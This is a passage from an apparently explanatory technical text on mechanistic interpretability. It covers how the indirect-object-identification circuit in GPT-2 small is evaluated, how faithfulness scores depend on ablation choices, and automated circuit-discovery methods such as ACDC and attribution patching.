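On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the steps run roughly in order of layers:

1. **Layers 0 and 3.** At the second "John", heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 attend to the first "John" and write information about where he appeared.
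2. **Layers 2 and 4.** At "went", heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend one token back and record that the previous token was "John".
3. **Layers 5 and 6.** At the second "John", the induction heads search for a position that follows an earlier "John". They attend to "went" and add to the information about where the first "John" is.
4. **Layers 7 and 8.** At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They copy his name and the position signal to the end of the sentence.
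5. **Layers 9 and 10.** Both signals enter the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and shift their attention away from "John". These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and raise her logit.
6. **Layers 9 to 11.** The backup name movers make smaller contributions. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower her logit, but she almost always still finishes ahead of "John".

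## Testing whether the circuit explains the model

Path patching tests the IOI circuit one connection at a time. It can't show whether the 26 heads are enough to do the task together, or whether the model also uses heads that the search missed. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for judging a circuit as a whole: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

### The three criteria

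To run the circuit on its own, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the ABC prompts, where no name repeats. F(C) is the mean logit difference of the circuit C when run this way, and F(M) is the same measure for the full model M. C \ K and M \ K are the circuit and the full model with a set of heads, K, knocked out.

    Faithfulness:  |F(M) − F(C)| is small
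    Completeness:  |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of heads in C
    Minimality:    for every head v in C, some set K of other heads in C makes
                   |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| large

A faithful circuit does the task about as well as the model. A complete circuit still performs about as well as the model when researchers knock out the same heads in both. In a minimal circuit, every head affects performance under at least some conditions.

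Suppose a model contains two separate chains of heads, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR, so either chain alone gives a logit difference of 3. Removing any head breaks its chain. As a circuit, C₁ is perfectly faithful, because it and the full model both score 3. But it isn't complete, because removing K = C₁ from both leaves an empty circuit that scores 0, while the model still scores 3 through C₂.

The circuit that contains both chains is complete and minimal. Removing a single head changes nothing, because the other chain takes over, but once K = C₂ has been removed, removing any head of C₁ lowers the score from 3 to 0.

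### How the IOI circuit scored

The circuit's mean logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's score.

Nobody can check completeness exhaustively, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested ten random sets, each class of heads in turn, and sets that a greedy search built one head at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. The random sets and the classes gave small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference.

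One of the greedy sets consisted of both previous token heads, induction head 5.5, and negative name mover 10.7. The other sets were just as mixed, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. Still, the result shows that the circuit is incomplete. C \ K and M \ K differ only in the components outside the circuit, so some of those components can have a large effect once certain circuit heads are removed.

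In the minimality test, removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the full logit difference for some choice of K. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the score from 1.01 to 0.24. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely passed, as removing either one lowered the score only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test ignores the direction of the change, so head 9.6 counted as necessary even though removing it after the other two name movers raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

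As a baseline, Wang and colleagues ran a smaller circuit without the negative name movers, the backup heads and the three "fuzzy" heads. It had half as many heads as their own circuit but was more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the full model. Random and class-by-class knockouts showed that it was much less complete, although the greedy search found similarly bad sets for both circuits. The smaller circuit would have seemed better if judged on faithfulness alone, partly because omitting heads that lower the right name's score offsets omitting heads that raise it.

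### What the circuit leaves out

All 12 MLP layers keep working normally in these tests, so the 87% is the score of the 26 heads plus every MLP layer. The model prefers "John" if the first MLP layer is removed, or if all the others are removed together, but the account doesn't explain what any of these layers compute.

Listing the MLP layers as part of the circuit would not fill this gap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks, because they contain largely the same MLP blocks. Knowing that an MLP block belongs to the IOI circuit therefore reveals little about how the model solves this task in particular.

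### Prompts that repeat both names

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, it should do worse when the right answer repeats too. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. As a control, they added the same kind of sentence about John.

| Added sentence | Mean logit difference | Probability of IO | Prompts where the model prefers S |
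|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| About the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| About the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence itself does no harm. The prediction was correct, although the researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

The same result is also hard to reconcile with their account. A procedure that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output, yet the model still ranks the right name higher on more than three quarters of these prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* examined this by running both the model and the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. The study added "Mary was happy" to mention Mary twice, and another sentence about her to mention her three times.

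| Mentions of the indirect object | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it is meant to explain because of how the test was done. The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John". In the full model, these heads also run at the second "Mary" and detect that the name has appeared before. The knockout replaces their outputs there with averages, so the S-inhibition heads receive only the information that John repeats, which in effect marks John as the wrong answer. The study calls this "S2 hacking". It can't happen on ordinary IOI prompts, where only John repeats.

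The distortion is clearest in duplicate token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6. Head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".

To find out how the model handles these prompts, the study restored the paths that start at the second "Mary". This added 10 edges to the circuit's 110, and the circuit's score fell to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. With three mentions of Mary, adding 20 edges gave 78%. A new path patching search found no heads that needed adding. The same 26 heads therefore seem to handle all three kinds of prompt, which supports the roles that Wang and colleagues gave them but not the simple procedure of discarding repeated names. Both percentages are below the 90% on ordinary prompts, so the circuit is still missing something.

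The model's choice between two repeated names depends partly on which came first. With two mentions of Mary, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when she came first and 1.20 when John did. Previous token head 2.2 may contribute to this. Its average attention score from the word after a name back to that name was about 0.57 for the first name in the prompt and 0.27 for the second.

Where the extra "Mary" appears also matters. An informal 2026 test used 128 matched pairs of prompts that mentioned either "Mary Park" or a park with a neutral name. Using Mary's name lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and the model still preferred the right answer on 94.5% of prompts, compared with 95.4% for the neutral name. The duplicate token heads still attended from "Mary" in the park's name back to the person's name. Detecting a repeat is therefore not enough to make the model avoid a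 name, but the test didn't use patching, so it can't show what else the S-inhibition heads respond to.

### How the score depends on the ablation

A circuit's score depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model, and S2 hacking is an extreme case of this general problem. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in such a test, including what to ablate, what values to replace it with and at which positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

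They then varied the test of the IOI circuit:

- Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by knocking out whole heads. Knocking out connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when the test also respected the circuit's token positions. This version best represents the original hypothesis.
- Replacing outputs with values from single ABC prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
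- Ignoring the circuit's token positions also lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more ABC prompts raised them steadily. The original test used about seven per template.
- The circuit scored higher on prompts that name the subject first than on those that name the indirect object first.

The percentage depends even on whether one averages before or after dividing. The original 87% is the circuit's mean logit difference divided by the model's mean. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the means gives 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The second method also gave substantially higher results on the real data.

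Scores also varied widely between individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the mean.

They argue that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform, and they do not conclude that one kind of ablation is correct. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. The connection can be left out if the ablation instead swaps in values from another prompt, because the positions are the same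 in every prompt.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 MLP neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B and set them to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. This reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so the model depended on them without using them to tell one capital from another.

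For the IOI task, Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that make the model output a name at all. Mean ablation leaves those components out.

### Statistical tests of circuits

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect circuit or a random one would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six published circuits:

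- **Equivalence**: the circuit should outscore the model on about half of the prompts, within a margin of 10 percentage points.
- **Independence**: once the circuit is knocked out, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
- **Minimality**: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit and assume to be useless.

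The IOI circuit failed all three tests, as did a circuit in GPT-2 small for comparing years. Two circuits that researchers had compiled into transformers from known programs passed all three, so the tests can be passed. In toy transformers, an induction circuit passed the tests of independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test.

Equivalence is a demanding standard because it counts only which score is higher. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model, so its faithfulness isn't due to chance, even though it is far from a perfect account of the model.

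Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with the earlier minimality result because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues removed whole heads and could choose the conditions in which each one mattered most, while Shi and colleagues removed edges from the otherwise intact circuit. An edge that matters only when another is missing would count as necessary by the first method but not by the second.

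The damage done by removing a circuit can be a misleading way to judge it. When the researchers replaced activations with values from altered prompts, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out the IOI circuit alone. This pattern disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead. They suspect that using values from altered prompts makes the results sensitive to quirks of the dataset.

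### Reproducing the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small rarely gets an IOI prompt wrong, so a circuit can score well on average without explaining any of the errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore tested circuits separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. They tested the original circuit and three found by automated methods (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning). They generated 100,000 prompts, and the model wrongly preferred the subject's name on 884 of them. They ran each circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the correct cases, and counted how often it chose the same name as the model.

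| Circuit | Correct choices matched, mean ablation | Errors matched, mean ablation | Correct choices matched, resampling | Errors matched, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the original circuit reproduces 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its errors. Overall, it agrees with the model on about 98.8% of prompts, while a rule that always named the indirect object would agree on 99.1%. Agreement on the choice of name therefore gives almost no evidence for the circuit unless researchers examine the errors separately.

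At least on this task, the circuit matches the model's correct choices more often than its errors even when close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse, are accounted for. Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct case where the model's preference was about equally strong. The original circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct choices and 14.8% of the errors.

The data used in the automated searches might also have contained too few errors. All three methods tried to match the model's full output distribution, so their objective didn't favour right answers, but errors made up only about 1% of the data. When the researchers gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct choices fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect prompts had a similar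 effect. Rarity explains only part of the problem, though. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the prompts used for the search, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

The gap between how well circuits reproduce errors and correct choices doesn't appear in every case. For a small transformer that completes Python documentation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct choices under mean ablation. On several sets of science questions, much of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared cases where the model's preferences were equally strong.

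### Adding heads to recover the errors

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the original IOI circuit was missing. They considered 3,574 ways to add a head at a particular position, used gradients to pick promising candidates, and then tested those exactly. Their search favored circuits that reproduced the model's errors, and it penalized extra nodes and any drop of more than half a percentage point in agreement on correct choices.

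The final extension added 63 head-position nodes to the original 26. On 26,000 held-out prompts, where the model made 225 errors, the extension raised the share of those errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the model's correct choices fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The extended circuit therefore reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct choices. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct choices fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the search had allowed.

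Extra heads might improve the match just by making the circuit more like the full model, so the researchers also tried adding random sets of nodes with the same structure. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. The extension might also have just made the circuit more likely to output "John". To test this, they added a constant to the subject's score in the original circuit, chosen to do as much damage as the extension on prompts the model gets right. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The extension therefore distinguishes the prompts the model gets wrong from those it gets right. Under resampling, the extension also raised the share of errors reproduced from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct choices from 91.4% to 97.7%.

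They traced the 137 recovered errors to two computations that the original circuit leaves out. The more common one starts from the object that changes hands. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney gives "a bone", and the model wrongly names Courtney as the recipient. The steps are as follows:

1. Added heads read information from the object's position and pass it on.
2. This changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name at S2.
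3. The altered output enters the name movers' queries, so they attend more to the subject.
4. The name movers copy the wrong name.

Inserting only the changed S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries made the original circuit choose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. To test the object's role, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from its position with what they would have taken from "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the replacement with the S-inhibition heads held at their earlier outputs, it no longer corrected 68 of those prompts. The object therefore acts largely through the S-inhibition heads, but it is unknown which of its properties matters.

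The other computation alters the keys that later heads match against when attending to the right name. It starts at the first mention of the indirect object, where heads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10 write information that the MLP layers transform further. With the altered keys, the name movers attend to the right name less and the negative name movers attend to it more, and both changes favour the subject. Inserting the changed keys at that position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while changing the keys anywhere else reproduced none.

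Wang and colleagues had set these keys aside, which was reasonable for the average prompt but not for some prompts the model gets wrong. The two computations also overlap, since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137.

The extended circuit is more than three times as large as the original and still fails to reproduce a quarter of the errors. Zhang and colleagues traced the mechanisms in only one circuit, and they treat reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Even so, they found parts of the computation that researchers had missed for four years while relying on average scores.

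### Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

The original circuit, its smaller baseline and the extended version all do well on ordinary IOI prompts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria could ever single out one explanation. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for its parameters.

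One study used networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of all its possible subnetworks, or circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

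As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

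These circuits only had to match the network's output, which tests faithfulness. In the OR example, C₁ and C₂ would both pass this test but fail completeness, so a stricter test might reduce the number of circuits. But Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started from a proposed algorithm and checked that changes to its variables had the same effects as matching changes to the neurons. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches in the XOR network, including some for each.

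If researchers want to predict or control a model, they may accept any of several explanations that work equally well. If they want to know how the model actually works, explanations that propose different algorithms can't all be right. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one is right, because several may be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network outside its circuit. They acknowledge that their toy networks may not represent large language models.

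Later work found similar ambiguity in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, but the tokens ranged from common to rare. The circuits had different edges for different frequencies, but edges found with one set of tokens also helped with the others, so the differences don't necessarily mean that a model handles rare tokens in its own way. In every model above the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

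Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one of many equivalent subgraphs. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two. Different circuits can also reflect real differences within a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from variants of one task could perform poorly on each other's prompts.

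The choice of test can hide this ambiguity. Keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, rather than only those the search had chosen, raised the accuracy of the Pythia circuits by up to 85 percentage points. On the IOI circuit, however, Miller and colleagues found that testing connections instead of heads raised the score. Researchers therefore can't assume that the coarser test always errs in the same direction.

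Yavuz measured the ambiguity directly in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using questions that took two steps to answer, such as naming the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model was asked only for the main character. This usually changed the model's preferred answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

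Such alternatives were more common when the right answer had a small lead. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where it led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. In the other nine of those 13, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions.

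## Automating the search for circuits

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by path patching into a few heads at a time and using the results to decide where to look next. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier head and a later one, which makes 28,512 connections to test, counting queries, keys and values separately. Path patching takes two runs per connection once the original and ABC runs are stored. Testing every connection would therefore take about 57,000 runs for one pair of prompts, and more than 11 million for 200 pairs.

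Working backwards from the logits avoids most of these tests, because a researcher examines only heads that feed something already in the circuit. But someone still has to judge which effects are large enough to follow at every round. The number of connections also grows roughly with the square of the number of heads, so Chinchilla, with 5,120 heads, has more than a thousand times as many connections as GPT-2 small.

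### How ACDC removes edges

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided this kind of research into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, along with prompts and a metric. They choose what units to study, such as heads or neurons. Then they patch repeatedly to strip away everything that doesn't matter. The algorithm they proposed, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the last step:

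1. Represent the model as a graph. For GPT-2 small, the nodes are the input, the heads (split into queries, keys and values), the MLP layers and the output. They have 32,923 edges between them.
2. Run the model on corrupted prompts, such as the ABC prompts, and store the activations.
3. Start with every edge in the circuit, and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
4. At each node, test the incoming edges one at a time, starting with those from the latest layers. To cut an edge, replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier stay cut.
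5. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. If cutting the edge raised it by less than a threshold, τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

If G is the full model and H is the current circuit, the rule is to remove edge e when

    KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.20. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.23, the edge stays out, and 0.23 becomes the baseline for the next edge. The threshold therefore limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase.

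Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence to the logit difference because a search that maximizes the logit difference can find a circuit that does the task better than the model. During one such run on the IOI task, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. KL divergence is zero for the full model and can't go lower, so outperforming the model doesn't improve a circuit's score.

A run on 50 IOI prompts took eight minutes on one A100 GPU when the graph didn't split heads into queries, keys and values. Larger experiments that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

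### What ACDC recovered and missed

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had already traced by hand. One was for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, which were all in the published circuit and covered all five of its component types.

On the IOI task, with τ at 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all of them in the published circuit. They come from only three of the circuit's seven classes, and the negative name movers are missing. Lowering τ to about 0.004 gave 443 edges and added the negative name movers, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not included, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When the search used the logit difference, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold.

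ACDC can also miss redundant heads. When either of two heads is enough to produce a behavior (an OR gate), the algorithm removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer.

To score the searches, they varied the threshold and plotted the share of correct edges against the share of false ones. The area under this curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random guessing. They compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, an older method that trains a mask to select the nodes to keep:

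| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task metric | Subnetwork Probing, KL divergence | Subnetwork Probing, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

ACDC did best with KL divergence, but with the wrong metric it was little better than chance on the IOI task and worse than chance on Greater-Than. The replacement values mattered too. On two transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it used corrupted activations but recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zeros.

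These scores are computed as if the hand-traced circuits were correct, which is questionable. On the Python documentation task, a 34-edge ACDC circuit closely matched the 37-edge published one. But the full model had a mean logit difference of 0.48, while ACDC's circuit scored −1.7 and the published one −1.6, so both usually gave a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one. A 258-edge ACDC circuit scored 0.58.

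### Attribution patching

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches together. Let L be the metric, a a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the other prompt. Activation patching measures L(a′) − L(a). A first-order Taylor expansion approximates this as

    L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a)ᵀ ∂L/∂a

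The approximation is the patched activation minus the original one, multiplied by the gradient. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so each pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. The saving is very large for small components such as neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and activation patching would need a separate run for each.

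The estimate would be exact if the rest of the model were linear. A softmax can make it badly wrong. Take a toy head that chooses between "Mary" and "John" and, with full attention, adds 4 to the attended name's logit. If w is its attention to "Mary" and d is her attention score minus John's, then

    w = 1 / (1 + e^−d)        contribution to logit difference = 8w − 4

Suppose d is 8 on the original prompt, so w is 0.9997. Patching in the query from the other prompt would change d to −2 and w to 0.12, lowering the logit difference by 7.0. But the softmax is saturated at d = 8, where the slope of w is only about 0.0003. Multiplying this slope by the change of −10 in d predicts that w will fall by 0.003 and the logit difference by 0.03. Attribution patching would therefore rate the query as unimportant, although patching it switches which position the head mainly attends to.

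Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. In the toy example this gives the right answer, 7.0, because everything after the softmax is linear. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In tests on Pythia-12B, the correction removed many of the cases where the method had missed an important query or key.

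Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 10 directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about 0. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They recommend using the estimates only to rank components and then checking the highest-ranked ones with real patching. This removes false positives, but an important component with a very low estimate may never be checked.

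### Scoring edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to edges. A receiver reads the sum of everything written to the residual stream before it, so the gradient at its input is the same for every edge that enters there. The score for an edge from u to v is

    score(u → v) = (u_corrupted − u_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂(input of v)

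Edge attribution patching (EAP) sorts the edges by the absolute size of this score and keeps the top k. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. ACDC tests each edge once, so its compute grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that it grows exponentially.

EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, although its estimates can be inaccurate. On the Python documentation task, the estimated scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. EAP also can't use KL divergence when it takes the gradient on the intact model, because the divergence is at its minimum there and every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better than EAP alone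 on the Python documentation task.

Matching a published circuit is also a poor test of whether a circuit works, since one missing edge can disable a circuit while barely changing its overlap with the published one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-traced IOI circuit was 0% faithful. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than was 51% faithful. On subject–verb agreement, an EAP circuit overlapped heavily with one found by real activation patching but performed much worse, probably because it lacked an edge from the input to the first MLP layer.

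### Averaging the gradient

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested EAP-IG, a version of EAP that adds integrated gradients. EAP-IG moves the input embeddings in steps from one prompt towards the other and averages the gradients along the way, rather than taking the gradient only on the original prompt. Each step scores all the edges at once, so EAP-IG takes only a few times as much compute as EAP.

The toy head shows why this helps. The average slope of w at d = 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, which are evenly spaced between 8 and −2, is 0.089. With this slope, the predicted fall in the logit difference when d changes by −10 is 7.1, close to the true 7.0. In the subject–verb experiment, EAP-IG's circuit was faithful at a size where EAP's was not, although EAP's overlapped more with the circuit found by activation patching.

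EAP-IG can also sometimes detect redundant inputs. When an OR gate is fully on, a small change to either input has no effect, so EAP scores both as zero. If both inputs weaken together as the prompt changes, the output eventually falls, and from that point both have a gradient.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, took a different approach, adding the next term of the Taylor expansion:

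    L(a′) − L(a) ≈ δᵀ ∂L/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ,  where δ = a′ − a

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Calculating δᵀHδ takes one extra backward pass per component and doesn't require building H. For large changes, they split the move from a to a′ into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

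| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

The five-step correction and ten-step integrated gradients use the same number of backward passes and have similar errors. On Pythia-410M, a single correction made the estimates much worse because the change in activation was too large for it. On factual recall, even five steps left an error of almost 50%, so the correction is not a general solution. Zhang and Wang integrated gradients separately for each head, which takes much more compute than moving the whole input, as EAP-IG does. They estimated that their method would take about 25 GPU-days per task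 on the largest models.

They also use the size of the second term relative to the first to flag unreliable estimates. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect on the IOI task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The test flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The paper calls 4.11 a duplicate token head, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a previous token head. On Pythia-410M, the recommended cutoff caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

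### Learning which edges to keep

Subnetwork Probing gives each node a mask value between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its original and corrupted activations, then adjusts all the values together by gradient descent. The training objective rewards a close match to the full model and penalizes keeping many nodes. After training, the method rounds each value to 0 or 1. Edge pruning does the same with a mask value for every edge, so it can keep a head while removing most of its connections.

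Because the method trains the mask values together, it can account for interactions between components, which a ranking of separate scores can't do. But it requires a full optimization for each task, and usually another for each circuit size. Joint training can also still miss redundant components. In the OR-gate test, Subnetwork Probing also kept only one of the two inputs, because the penalty on size favors dropping the other. Circuits from edge pruning, like those from ACDC and EAP-IG, also reproduce the model's errors poorly.

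The MIB benchmark compares these methods on several tasks and models without relying on hand-traced circuits. It scores circuits of different sizes on how much of the model's performance they recover and how closely they match the model's behavior. A circuit that leaves out heads like 10.7 can score well on the first measure but badly on the second. Attribution methods and learned masks scored best.

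A good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a gradient method designed to find faithful sets of edges. On 12 of 13 tasks, it estimated the effects of individual components less accurately than plain attribution patching did. They don't conclude that GIM fails to find faithful sets of edges. A researcher who wants a working circuit may need a different method from one who wants to know how much each head matters.

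### Path patching on a smaller model

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Accelerated Path Patching, which reduces the number of heads that path patching has to test. The method begins with pruning, a family of techniques for making models smaller. The pruning algorithm scores each head by the size of its weights and activations, which takes only a few forward passes.

That score often removes heads that matter for one particular task, such as induction heads. Andersen and colleagues therefore added a second score, which favours heads whose activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. This second score can miss previous token heads, which behave the same way on both prompts, so the method keeps every head that passes either test. Automated path patching then searches the remaining heads.

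In tests on five tasks and four models with up to 7 billion parameters, pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and the whole procedure took 60% to 93% less time than path patching the full model. However, the circuits it found were less complete. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the method found 18 of the 21 heads that path patching had found, plus one other, and recovered 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for path patching. In GPT-2 large, it found 92 of the 193 heads and recovered 68%, compared with 93%.

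Across all the tests, the faster method found on average about 64% of the heads that full path patching found. Much of this loss can't be undone after pruning, because path patching then searches only the heads that remain. In GPT-2 large, for example, pruning removed almost half of the IOI heads. Andersen and colleagues describe the overlap as substantial, but for a researcher who needs a complete circuit, the result is only a first draft.

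### Attribution without patching or gradients

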